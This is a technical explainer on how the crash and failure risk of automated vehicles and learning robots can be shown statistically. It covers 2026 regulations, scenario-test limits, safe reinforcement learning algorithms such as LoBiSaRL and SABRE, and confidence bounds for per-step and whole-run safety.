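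The simulated traffic also has to be realistic. In the model, each driver's next action depends only on the current situation, and crashes happen when a driver briefly overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities of human error to match real crash frequencies, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than an independent prediction would be. Matching human crash rates also doesn't prove that the simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car.

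Autoware received the true positions of other road users in these laps too, so the rate leaves out any crashes that faulty perception would cause. But Autoware may look worse relative to human drivers because the simulation counts every contact, including those below 5 mph, while official crash records usually miss many minor ones.

None of these assumptions is likely to account for a factor of 1,000. But if a system's estimated crash rate were half the human rate, the conclusion that it was safer could depend on any one of them.

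### Approval rules in late 2026

The newest rules for fully automated driving require an argument about overall safety and leave much of the choice of statistics to the manufacturer. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two regulations, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, because countries belong to different treaties.

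Neither Regulation 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation had become binding law everywhere by early December. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it can be adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the treaty for the Global Technical Regulation requires each country to start its own process of bringing the rules into national law.

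Both instruments require a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the standard as safety at least equal to a competent and careful human driver's, with no fixed test procedures. The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass or fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A guidance document on the evidence manufacturers should supply was before the forum in November (GlobalAutoRegs 2026), and further amendments will follow.

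The manufacturer therefore must turn "competent and careful" into a number before it can test the claim. The average human crash rate used in the Michigan comparison would be too lenient a benchmark because it includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

The EU's approval rule for fully automated vehicles sets scenario parameters and criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, including those from simulation (EUR-Lex). The version issued in 2022 also includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula.

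The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which approved vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't set a number of test runs or a confidence level. In 2025, the government planned to have the full approval scheme running in the second half of 2027.

ISO standards also leave the criteria for road tests open. ISO 34502 sets out a process for testing automated driving by scenario, and ISO 21448 asks developers to choose a criterion for acceptable risk and a validation target, such as a distance to drive. For industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, assigns reliability levels to protective functions such as the emergency stop. A common level requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the reliability and layout of the components. It doesn't include cases where the robot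 drops a part or hits an obstacle while the protective functions work as designed.

### The case for scenario tests, and its limits

Scenario tests with fixed pass rules are still useful. A full set of car, pedestrian and bicycle tests under Regulation 152 takes 44 runs if nothing fails, far fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% limit at a single condition. Strict tolerances on speed and position make the results repeatable, so laboratories can check each other's results and manufacturers have a clear target. Authorities also need results that they can explain to politicians and the public, as Op den Camp and de Gelder point out, and a pass or fail result is easier to explain than an importance weight.

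The rules also reject very bad systems. In the car-to-car tests, a car that fails half its runs would meet the count about once in 19,000 attempts, while one that fails 1% of its runs would meet it 99.6% of the time. The rules work less well for failure rates in between, since a car that fails 10% of its runs is more likely than not to meet the count.

More tests of the same kind would narrow that gap but wouldn't produce an average risk. Regulation 152 gives a failure at 20 km/h the same weight as one at 60 km/h, regardless of how often each speed occurs in traffic or how much harm results. Its tests also take place on flat, dry roads in good light, so they provide no direct evidence about rain or darkness. Michigan's competency test has a related limitation, because one collision in any run fails the competency whether the tested situation arises every day or once in a lifetime of driving.

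The same caution applies to a small number of passes. On Michigan's test track, a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software passed five cases with a left-turning vehicle and five with a child dummy crossing the road. Even if the five cases in each scenario were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on that scenario's failure rate would be 45%. These runs were presented only as a demonstration that the method works on a real car.

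An authority can sensibly use scenario tests to reject bad systems early and then require separate evidence about average risk from the systems that pass. If it also wants protection in rare conditions, it needs a limit on p(x) in those conditions.

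## Letting a system act only where failure is inferred to be unlikely

A robot or vehicle can keep collecting pass or fail labels in service, after its approval tests are over. Suppose a car chooses its own approach speed and records, at each obstacle, whether it stopped in time. After every encounter it can refit its failure curve and limit itself to speeds at which failure looks rare enough. An error in the curve does more harm in service than on a test track, because the car acts on it immediately. If the error rules out a safe speed, the car also stops collecting the labels that could correct it.

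Computer scientists study this problem as *safe reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the safe version, the program must also keep failures rare while it learns. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) describes an algorithm called LoBiSaRL that models the failures with a GLM. The algorithm aims to keep a whole run of actions safe, but it builds on a rule for single actions.

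### The rule for a single action

Let φ be the list of m features that describe an action and its situation, such as speed, load and distance. The model is logit p = φ·w, where w is the list of unknown weights. Before each action, the system fits weights ŵ to all its past labels by maximum likelihood. It then allows an action only if

φ·ŵ + c‖φ‖ ≤ logit p0.

The first term is the estimated linear predictor, and the second is a margin for uncertainty. From the allowed actions, the system picks the one it expects to be most useful. (The papers model the probability of safety, so they subtract the margin from the predicted safety. The rule is the same.)

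The norm ‖φ‖ measures how unfamiliar an action is. To compute it, the system first builds the *design matrix* from the features of its past runs:

V = Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ, and then ‖φ‖ = √(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ).

Take a model with two features, the constant 1 and the speed. After 50 runs at 40 km/h and 50 at 60 km/h, V is

| | Constant | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 5,000 |
| Speed | 5,000 | 260,000 |

The norm is then 0.10 at 50 km/h, 0.14 at 40 and 60, and 0.32 at 20 and 80. It depends only on the speeds of the runs, not on their results.

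The multiplier c converts this norm into a margin on the logit scale:

c = (3σ/ξ) √ln(3/Δ).

Here σ is a bound on the noise in the labels, and it equals 0.5 when each label is either 0 or 1. The number ξ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve in the relevant range. The slope at failure probability p is p(1 − p), which is also a run's weight in logistic regression. Where the curve is flat, a large change in the linear predictor hardly changes the labels, so the margin has to be wide.

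### 94,000 runs for one logit

At a failure probability of 1%, the slope is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With Δ at 0.05, the multiplier is

c = (1.5 / 0.0099) × √ln 60 = 151.5 × 2.02 = 307.

After the 100 runs in the example, the margin at 50 km/h would be 307 × 0.10, or about 31 logits. The system would reject 50 km/h even if the fitted chance of failure there were one in a trillion.

A margin of one logit would be useful. It would let the system take an action with an estimated failure probability of 0.37% under a tolerance of 1%. If all n runs have the same features, ‖φ‖ is 1/√n, so a margin of one logit needs c² runs, or about 94,000. The table compares this with the usual large-sample 95% interval and with a newer bound, for runs at a condition where the failure probability equals the tolerance:

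| Tolerance | Runs with the formula for c | Runs with the newer bound | Runs with the large-sample interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,137 | 652 | 43 |
| 1% | 94,000 | 5,900 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 9.2 million | 58,700 | 3,845 |

At 1%, the formula requires about 240 times as many runs as the large-sample interval. A factor of 25 arises because σ is set as if every label were as noisy as a coin toss, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while labels with a 1% failure rate have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The remaining factor of nearly 10 arises because the formula's proof doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough here because 388 runs would include only about four failures.

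Even 94,000 runs are too few under the formal definition of ξ. It defines ξ as the smallest slope over all features with an ordinary length of at most 1 and all weights within a distance of 1 from the true ones. An action can have a failure probability of 1% only if the true weights have a length of at least 4.595. The definition then includes linear predictors as extreme as 5.595, where the slope is only 0.0037. This raises c to 823 and the number of runs to about 677,000.

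LoBiSaRL also assumes that the weight vector has a length of at most √m, where m is the number of features. The linear predictor's absolute value can't exceed the product of the weight and feature vectors' lengths, so the predictor lies between −√m and √m. A failure probability of 1% corresponds to a predictor of −4.595, and 4.595² is about 21.1, so the model needs at least 22 features to predict a probability that low. A tolerance of 0.1% needs at least 48 features.

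These limits exclude ordinary models, although Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto say that they lose no generality. The invented car from the braking example has two features, so the limit on the length of its weights is 1.41. If the assessor centres and scales speeds between 20 and 100 km/h so that the features have a length of at most 1, the car's weights have a length of 7.25. A two-feature model within the limit cannot predict a failure probability below about 20%.

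### What the original theorem covers

The formula for c comes from work on *bandits*, problems where a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns from each result. Li, Lu and Zhou (2017) proved it in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* for choices such as which news article to show, where a bad choice means a lost click.

Their theorem gives the bound "for any" list of features, which could mean for each list separately or for all lists at once. The proof supports only the first, weaker reading, because it applies a standard inequality to one fixed list. The confidence of 1 − Δ therefore covers one action that the system fixed in advance, but the safety rule checks every available action at every step. LoBiSaRL nevertheless claims its version of the bound for all situations and actions together. A developer can cover a finite number of checks by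 dividing Δ among them. With a million checks, c rises from 307 to 641, and a margin of one logit takes about 411,000 runs.

The theorem also assumes that labels are independent given the features. A system that chooses its actions from earlier results breaks this assumption, and dividing Δ doesn't fix that. Li, Lu and Zhou acknowledge the problem and use a different lemma for such data. The lemma covers all directions and all times together, but its multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. For 22 features and 100,000 labels, the printed formula gives a multiplier of 513. The proof seems to require an extra factor of 2, which raises the multiplier to about 1,030. A margin of one logit would then take over a million runs.

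The theorem also applies only after a *burn-in*, an initial amount of data that has to cover every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how much data there is in the least-explored direction, must be at least

(512 M²σ² / ξ⁴) × (m² + ln(3/Δ)),

where M is a bound on the curvature of the logistic function, which the authors set at 1/4. With 22 features and ξ at 0.0099, this comes to about 4 × 10¹¹. Each run adds at most 1 to the sum of the 22 eigenvalues, so the burn-in takes at least 9 trillion runs. By then the margin would be at most 0.0005 logits for every action. LoBiSaRL's version leaves this condition out.

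So the formula, taken literally, can't certify any action at a tolerance of 1%. The rule's form is still sound, because the margin is wide where the system has little experience and shrinks as it gains more. A developer could keep the form and set c by trial and error, as Li, Lu and Zhou allow in one of their algorithms, but the stated confidence would then be unproven.

### Tighter bounds and flat curves

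*Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the newer bound in the table. It weights each run by its own slope, p(1 − p), instead of using the smallest slope for every run, so the margin depends on the same information matrix as an ordinary confidence interval. For one repeated condition with a 1% failure rate, the burn-in is about 700 runs, and a margin of one logit takes about 5,900. These figures use the true weights, which are unknown in practice. A version that uses estimated weights has a larger constant and needs about 13,000 runs.

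This bound, too, covers one direction and assumes that earlier results didn't influence the choice of conditions. It suits a test campaign with a fixed plan better than a car that is learning on the road. Jun and colleagues compare it with a 2020 bound by Faury and colleagues, which allows adaptive choices and holds for every action and every time at once. However, the 2020 bound has an extra factor of √m, about 4.7 for 22 features, and another that grows as the length of the weights to the power 1.5, which is nearly 10 for weights of length 4.6. The user also has to know an upper limit on that length.

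*A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) removes that dependence on powers of the length for pass or fail labels. Like the profile-likelihood limits for a speed boundary, its method uses likelihood ratios, and it keeps the weights that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones. These sets of weights form a *confidence sequence*, which remains valid however often the system checks it. This is a better starting point than the formula for c for a system that refits its model after every action.

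A flat logistic curve makes learning harder, and better proofs can't entirely remove that difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study a program that gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each segment of its behaviour. The chance of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. When totals are large, the label is nearly always the same, so it barely helps the program distinguish good actions from bad ones.

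If L is the largest possible total, their algorithm's *regret* (the reward it loses compared with the best way of acting) includes a factor of e^(L/2). They also prove that every algorithm must have nearly the same factor in some problems. When L is 4.6, the logit distance between a 50% and a 1% failure rate, the factor is 10. Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so reaching the same average loss as without this factor takes about 100 times as many episodes. Splitting each segment in two and labelling the halves separately reduces the factor to about 3.

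*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to models with linear features. If the program instead receives a noisy measurement of the total reward, the exponential factor disappears. These results concern lost reward and don't give the number of runs needed to find a safety limit, but they are a strong argument for recording a distance or a force whenever the system can measure one.

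### SPO-LF and a map of every move

Three earlier algorithms use other information in place of millions of labels. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) assume that the system can predict exactly where each action will take it. Their algorithm, SPO-LF, still has to learn which places are safe and how much reward each one offers.

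A robot running SPO-LF senses the features of nearby places but can measure safety only where it stands. It enters a place only if the lower confidence limit on safety there clears the threshold, and only if it can reach the place through others that pass the same check and get back. A robot that followed these rules and otherwise only pursued reward often got stuck because the place it was trying to reach was not yet certified. In that case, SPO-LF sends the robot to the certified place with the largest norm, where a new measurement will be most informative.

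The paper keeps the burn-in condition and suggests two ways to meet it. The developer can supply initial data, or the robot can stay within a large region already known to be safe until it has collected enough. The paper's experiments used initial data, with 10 samples on a simulated grid and 40 in Safety-Gym, a simulator in which a robot has to avoid hazards. With a logistic curve and pass or fail labels, the condition requires an eigenvalue above 2,000 even at the curve's steepest point, but 40 samples can give an eigenvalue of at most 40.

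SPO-LF took no unsafe actions in either experiment. On the grid, a version that ignored safety averaged 3.4 unsafe actions, and random movement averaged 49. But the grid's safety threshold was only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result is weak evidence of how SPO-LF would perform at a tolerance of 1%. In Safety-Gym, each method had 200 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that an SPO-LF run includes an unsafe action is 1.5%.

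It is reasonable to assume known, deterministic movement for a robot on a grid, but a car on a wet road may not end up exactly where its controller predicts. The safety guarantee could then fail even with a perfect model of which places are safe, because the car might slide into an unsafe one.

### SABRE and a known safe way of acting

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, drop the assumption that the system's movement is known. Their algorithm, SABRE, instead requires a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that is safe in every situation. For a cleaning robot, this policy could be to stand still.

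SABRE gets its safety labels from a person, who judges between episodes whether a given action would have been safe in a situation the robot has already met. The robot can learn this way that driving off a staircase is unsafe without trying it. SABRE keeps every candidate safety function that is consistent with all the labels so far, and the robot takes an action only if all of these functions classify it as safe or if the known safe policy would choose it. To speed up learning, SABRE rewards the robot for visiting situations where the candidates give different results, then requests labels for those situations.

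The LoBiSaRL paper lists SABRE as using a GLM, but SABRE works with a more general class of yes-or-no functions. It assumes that each action in a given situation is either safe or unsafe, with no probability in between, so it can't represent an action that fails in 1% of attempts. It also assumes that the answers it receives about safety are correct. Under these assumptions, SABRE guarantees with certainty, not just high probability, that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training. But one wrong answer can eliminate the true safety function, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

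Bennett and colleagues also illustrate why a safe region grows slowly when tests give only yes-or-no answers. If all the safe examples lie in one cluster and all the unsafe ones in another, the dividing line could run anywhere between them. Numeric safety scores would show how quickly safety declines, and even noisy scores would locate the line much more closely. The same gap also makes logistic regression estimates infinite.

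The safe policy is the hardest requirement to meet for vehicles. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action. A vacuum cleaner can stay safe by standing still, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

### Crash constraints and tolerable failures

Some developers can tolerate failures. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) tune the controller of a four-legged robot that learns to jump, and describe its failures as "undesired but not catastrophic". Their method, EIC², needs no safe starting point and picks its first settings at random.

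A successful jump provides measurements of height and the electric current the robot used, while a failed jump provides only the fact that it failed. The method uses a Gaussian process to model the quantity that determines failure. A success gives a measured value below some threshold, while a failure shows only that the value was above it. The method estimates the threshold from the data, so nobody has to know in advance how much current is too much.

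EIC² multiplies each candidate's expected improvement by its probability of success and tries the settings with the highest score. If one candidate has an expected gain of 4 cm and a 50% chance of success, and another has an expected gain of 1 cm and a 99% chance, the scores are 2 and 0.99, so the robot tries the riskier jump. The GLM rule with a tolerance of 1% would forbid that jump, but EIC² applies a minimum success probability only to the settings it recommends at the end. On the real robot, EIC² found significantly higher jumps than manual tuning did.

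Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, review 110 studies on physical hardware. They treat constrained optimisation, safe optimisation and crash constraints as separate problems, and say that earlier reviews typically overlooked or conflated such variants. The distinction matters when choosing a method, because a method that learns to avoid crashes by experiencing them is unsuitable near people. According to the review, the field also lacks standard benchmarks for comparing methods on control problems.

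The three algorithms differ most in what the developer has to supply:

| Algorithm | Needed before the start | Labels | Failures while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO-LF | The result of every move and a set of safe places | Noisy safety measurements at visited places | None, with high probability |
| SABRE | A policy that is always safe | Correct yes-or-no answers on request | None, if the assumptions hold |
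| EIC² | No safe settings | Pass or fail, plus measurements after a pass | Accepted |

None of these methods is a good fit for a car that learns among other road users. SABRE comes closest if the car has a dependable fallback and people can accurately judge its recorded situations.

### Why the first actions need prior knowledge

The GLM rule has a *cold-start problem*. Before the first label, the design matrix V is zero and has no inverse, so the margin is infinite and the rule forbids every action. With 22 features, V has no inverse until the system has at least 22 labels from sufficiently different runs.

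Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, make the general point that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner starts with some actions that are guaranteed to be safe. For example, suppose two cars look the same, but only the first is safe at 30 km/h. Before either has moved, no data distinguish them, so any method that lets the first car drive at 30 km/h also lets the second.

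That guarantee has to come from outside the algorithm, for example from physics, a human supervisor or separate tests. If it comes from tests at one condition, it takes 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 1%. Any doubt about the starting set carries over to everything the system later infers from it, so the developer should count that doubt as part of Δ.

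Tests within a safe starting set must also be informative enough to justify expanding it. Suppose the invented car may drive at 20 and 30 km/h, where it fails in 0.14% and 0.45% of encounters. The next speed to add is 34 km/h, where the true failure rate is 0.7%. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the upper limit at 34 km/h would typically fall below 1% only after about 14,000 encounters at each of the two lower speeds. The car would fail about 83 times in those encounters, even though its failure rate never exceeded the tolerance. With c at 307, it would need 3.8 million encounters.

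Deliberately difficult tests need far fewer runs. If the logistic curve is correct, about 1,400 runs at 55 and 95 km/h would give the same precision at 34 km/h. The car would fail about 400 of them, which is acceptable with a soft target on a closed track but not in traffic. A developer who trusts the curve should therefore learn mostly from track tests and use pass or fail labels from the road mainly to check the result.

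## From one safe step to a safe run under random dynamics

A car with a perfect failure curve can still take an action that is safe now but leaves it with no safe action a moment later. Suppose it is driving towards a brick wall at 100 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 48 m to stop. At 60 m from the wall, a rule that checks only the next action lets it hold its speed for another half second, because it won't hit anything in that time. The car is then 46 m away and will hit the wall even under full braking. If it kept holding its speed and recorded a label every tenth of a second, it would record 16 more passes before the first failure.

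Checking further ahead along a single planned path isn't enough if movement is random. On a wet road, the car may end up closer to the wall than its controller predicted.

### How step risks add up

Small risks also accumulate when a safe action is always available. If each step fails with probability at most p0, whatever happened before it, the chance of k steps without a failure is at least

(1 − p0)^k.

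A system that is 99.9% safe per step is therefore 95.1% safe over 50 steps. To be 99% safe over 50 steps, it must be about 99.98% safe per step, which means it can fail at most about once in 5,000 steps. At ten steps per second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, and to be 99% safe for the hour, the system can fail at most about once in 3.6 million steps.

The product is valid only if p0 bounds the risk at each step after every possible history. A developer who knows only the overall failure probability at each step can add up the risks instead. For fifty steps at 0.1% each, the sum gives a run at most a 5% chance of failure, however the failures cluster, compared with 4.9% from the product.

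Verifying such small tolerances from labels takes a very large number of runs. For a margin of one logit, LoBiSaRL's formula requires about 228 million runs at a tolerance of 0.02%, compared with 94,000 at 1%.

### LoBiSaRL's reserve of safety

LoBiSaRL deals with the wall problem by keeping a safety margin in reserve. For each possible action, the GLM gives an upper limit on the linear predictor of failure. LoBiSaRL adds the most by which the predictor could rise before the end of the run and allows the action only if the total stays within logit p0. The algorithm doesn't need to know how likely each next state is. Instead, Wachi and colleagues assume three limits on how quickly things can change:

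- The features are smooth. If two combinations of state and action are a distance D apart, their features differ by at most L × D.
- The developer knows a *reference policy*, a cautious way of acting that keeps the change of state per step small. For a car, Wachi and colleagues suggest driving at a low constant speed. The reference action may itself vary with the state, but by at most R per unit of distance.
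- The change of state in one step has a hard cap of d + ηx. Here d is the largest possible change under the reference policy, x is how far the chosen action departs from the reference action, and η is the extra change per unit of departure.

The cap has to hold for every random outcome, including the unluckiest.

Together, these limits determine how much the features can change in one step. The state moves by at most d + ηx. The action can change by x_t (from the chosen action to the reference action), by R times the movement (as the reference action itself changes) and by x_{t+1} (from the new reference action to the next chosen action). LoBiSaRL multiplies the total by L to get the change in the features, then by √m, its limit on the length of the weight vector for m features. Adding up the steps from now, t, to the last step, T, gives the largest possible loss of margin:

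F = √m L × [(1 + R) d (T − t) + (1 + η(1 + R)) x_t + (2 + η(1 + R)) Σ x_τ + x_T],

where the sum runs over the steps strictly between t and T. Those steps have a larger coefficient because each departure counts twice, once when the system moves into the step and once when it moves out.

Take an invented robot whose action is its speed. The reference speed is 1 m/s, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and √m L is 0.05 per metre of movement or per m/s of speed. The reference speed never changes, so R is 0. The cap d is 0.1 m, and η is 0.1 m for each extra m/s. If the robot plans to drive 2 m/s faster than the reference speed for a whole run of 50 steps, the loss at the first step is:

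| Part of the formula | Cause | Loss (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + R) d (T − t) | Movement under the reference policy | 0.25 |
| (1 + η(1 + R)) x_t | Driving faster now | 0.11 |
| The sum and x_T | Driving faster later | 10.18 |

The first loss occurs even under the reference policy. The second is small if the robot immediately returns to its reference speed, but if it plans to drive fast throughout, the loss far exceeds any realistic margin. With 100 features, LoBiSaRL's limits keep the linear predictor at or above −10. For a 50-step run to be 99% safe, the predictor must be −8.51 or lower at every step, which leaves a margin of at most 1.49 logits. The robot could drive at most 0.24 m/s above its reference speed for the whole run, even if its first action were the safest that the model can represent.

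The reference policy only has to keep movement predictable, so that LoBiSaRL can reject actions that leave too little margin for the remaining steps. It doesn't have to be safe everywhere, unlike the fallback that SABRE requires. For example, a robot creeping at 1 m/s towards a wall 3 m away would hit it after 30 steps.

### Allowed actions and the fallback

When LoBiSaRL computes the set of allowed actions, it counts only the first two parts of the loss. This amounts to assuming that the robot will follow the reference policy from the next step on. If the learned policy's action is in the set, the robot takes it. Otherwise, the robot takes the closest allowed action.

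A penalty during training discourages the learned policy from departing too far from the reference policy. LoBiSaRL adjusts the penalty after each episode, based on the smallest safety margin in that episode.

To avoid the cold-start problem, LoBiSaRL computes a second limit by taking the linear predictor for the reference action in the first state and adding the largest possible rise since then. It uses the tighter of the two limits. This works only if the developer already knows how safe the reference action is at the start.

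The algorithm does not specify what to do when the set is empty, which can happen when the robot enters an unfamiliar state where both limits are poor. The sensible fallback is to follow the reference policy for the rest of the run, because the last successful check already covered that plan.

### An error in the guarantee for a whole run

The theorem that turns these checks into a guarantee contradicts the paper's own definitions. Wachi and colleagues write μ(z) for the probability of safety at the threshold, so μ(z) is 1 − p0. But their theorem gives the chance of a safe run from step t to step T as at least

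(1 − μ(z))^(T − t), which equals p0^(T − t).

With a tolerance of 0.1% and 50 steps, this is 10^−147, which is too small to be a useful guarantee. The error could also be dangerous. A developer who chose the threshold to raise the result of the printed formula could set μ(z) to 0.1%. The formula would then give a 95.2% chance of a safe run, even though each step could have a 99.9% chance of failure. The proof contains the same error, treating 1 − μ(z) as the chance of a safe label.

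The guarantee that follows from the definitions is

(1 − p0)^(T − t + 1).

The exponent is one larger because a run from t to T includes both end steps. Without the extra 1, the last action of every run would count as certainly safe. For 50 steps at 0.1% each, the corrected formula gives 95.1%. The formula requires the GLM's limit to be valid at every step, but the underlying bound covers only one action fixed in advance.

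### The grid experiment

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 cells. In each run of 50 steps, the agent moved up, down, left or right, and it went in the intended direction 80% of the time. It started with 10 labelled samples, and the most rewarding cells were far from the starting point. The table gives averages, with reward scaled so that an agent that ignores safety scores 1:

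| Method | Unsafe actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| LoBiSaRL | 0.0 | 0.76 |
| Rule that checks only the next action | 3.3 | 0.86 |
| Linear model of safety | 18.3 | 0.73 |
| Random moves | 23.2 | 0.32 |
| Reward only | 26.8 | 1.00 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about 12%. If the grids count as independent runs and none had an unsafe action, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an unsafe action in a run is 3.0%.

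The experiment was a weak test of the assumptions, though. The researchers generated the safety labels from a GLM, so they didn't test what happens when the failure curve has another shape. The linear model's 18.3 unsafe actions suggest that assuming the wrong shape can lead to more unsafe actions, but that method may differ from LoBiSaRL in other ways. The hard cap also holds automatically on a grid, where an agent can move at most one cell per step.

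### Where vehicles and robots break the assumptions

Momentum is the first difficulty for a car. The cap has to hold in every state, and a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 m in a tenth of a second even as it starts to brake. A low-speed reference policy therefore gives a small d only if the car is already slow. With d at 2.8 m and the robot's other constants, following the reference policy for 50 steps would add 6.8 logits to the safety margin. LoBiSaRL could still avoid the wall in principle, but its margin might be so wide that it rejected nearly everything else.

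LoBiSaRL allows no action at all if random disturbances have no maximum, as with bell-curve noise, because d is then infinite. A developer can instead choose a finite cap and count the chance of exceeding it as extra risk. If bell-curve noise in position has a standard deviation of 5 cm, it exceeds 15 cm at some point in 12.6% of 50-step runs, but 20 cm in only 0.3%. Real noise often has more extreme values than a bell curve, so the developer should check the cap against records. If 30,000 independent steps all stay within the cap, the 95% upper limit on the chance of exceeding it is 0.01% per step, or 0.5% per 50-step run.

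Cut-ins break the cap however cautiously the car drives. When another car moves into the lane, the gap ahead can drop from 60 m to 15 m in one step. The cap would have to allow for a 45 m jump at every step, which would use up about 110 logits over the run. Including the positions of cars in neighbouring lanes helps, because a car moving sideways at 1 m/s shifts only 10 cm per step. But a pedestrian can still appear suddenly from behind a parked van.

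Contact is a problem for robots that handle objects. When a gripper presses on a hard surface, the force may rise from zero to 100 N within a millimetre. If force is one of the features, L has to be very large to cover that change. If the feature is a contact flag, it jumps from 0 to 1 and no finite L is enough.

Slipping is similar, because an object held by friction stays in place until it suddenly starts to move. A dropped object falls 5 cm in the first tenth of a second and 15 cm in the next, even if the gripper follows its reference policy and stays still.

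The assumptions are reasonable for a slow arm moving through empty space, or for a warehouse robot at walking pace among fixed shelves. The developer can calculate L because it is a property of features they chose. But d and η describe the physical world. If the developer sets them too low, the margin will be too small, and the developer won't be able to tell from the calculation.

### Certifying the next step from recorded transitions

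Other researchers replace some of these assumptions with recorded *transitions*. A transition is a state and the state one step later, so it contains more information than a pass or fail label. Many of the resulting guarantees are *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that, with high confidence over the random sample, the failure probability is below a stated limit.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires no model of the system or smoothness constants. It uses a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. If h after a step is always at least γ times its value before the step, for some γ between 0 and 1, the system can't leave the safe region in that step. Software searches for an h that satisfies this condition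 for every sampled transition.

The guarantee covers all but a share a of the safe region, measured by volume. From the covered states, the chance of leaving in the next step is at most p0. With m adjustable coefficients in h, the required number of transitions is

N ≥ (2 / (a p0)) × (ln(1/Δ) + m + 1).

With a and p0 both at 5%, four coefficients and Δ at one in a million, this comes to 15,053 transitions. With that method, the software found a certificate in five of the paper's nine main examples. A tolerance of 0.02% at 95% confidence, still leaving out 5% of the region, would take about 1.6 million transitions.

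Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at every step, but acknowledge that this doesn't make every path safe. The excluded 5% is the main weakness, because a car whose software tends to keep small gaps could spend most of its time in that 5%.

The method also needs independent transitions from random points across the safe region. A simulator can supply them, but consecutive steps from one drive don't qualify.

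### Guarantees for several steps

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, describe a tool that uses the same kind of data to limit risk over a fixed number of steps. LUCID looks for a function that is at most b in the starting region, at least 1 in the unsafe region and expected to rise by at most c per step. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

1 − (b + cT).

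For a simple one-dimensional system, the tool gives a lower limit of 93.07% on the probability of staying safe for 15 steps. With the same function, that limit would fall to zero after about 235 steps.

The method is much less precise when a neural network controls a simulated car overtaking another. LUCID's lower limit on the probability of safety is 53.66% over only five steps, and the calculation took 94 minutes. Ordinary simulation gave about 95% to 100% safety across the benchmarks, but only from selected starting points, whereas LUCID's limit applies to the whole starting region.

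But in these benchmarks, LUCID certified safety only under the dynamics it had estimated from the data. Extending the result to the true system requires a large enough allowance for estimation error, which would lower the limit further.

It also matters whether a guarantee covers the whole run or each moment separately. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) describes a system that starts with one control setting known to be safe and gradually tries others. The method assumes smooth dynamics, known bounds on that smoothness and a way to return the system to its starting conditions. The paper defines the safety of a run as the lowest probability of being in the safe region at any single time, so the guarantee covers each moment separately.

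If the chance of being safe is 99% at each of 50 steps, the chance of staying safe throughout could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 99% if the same 1% of paths are unsafe at every step and 50% if a different 1% are unsafe at each step. A developer who needs the whole run to be safe would have to divide the permitted risk among the steps.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, prove a guarantee for whole runs by multiplying per-step bounds. They assume that the developer knows exactly how the current state and a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, determine the next state, but doesn't know the distribution of the disturbances. Software uses independent samples of the disturbances to find a region that the system leaves with probability at most p0 per step. This bound holds for every state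 in the region simultaneously, so the chance of staying there for k steps is at least (1 − p0)^k, which is the form LoBiSaRL's theorem should have had.

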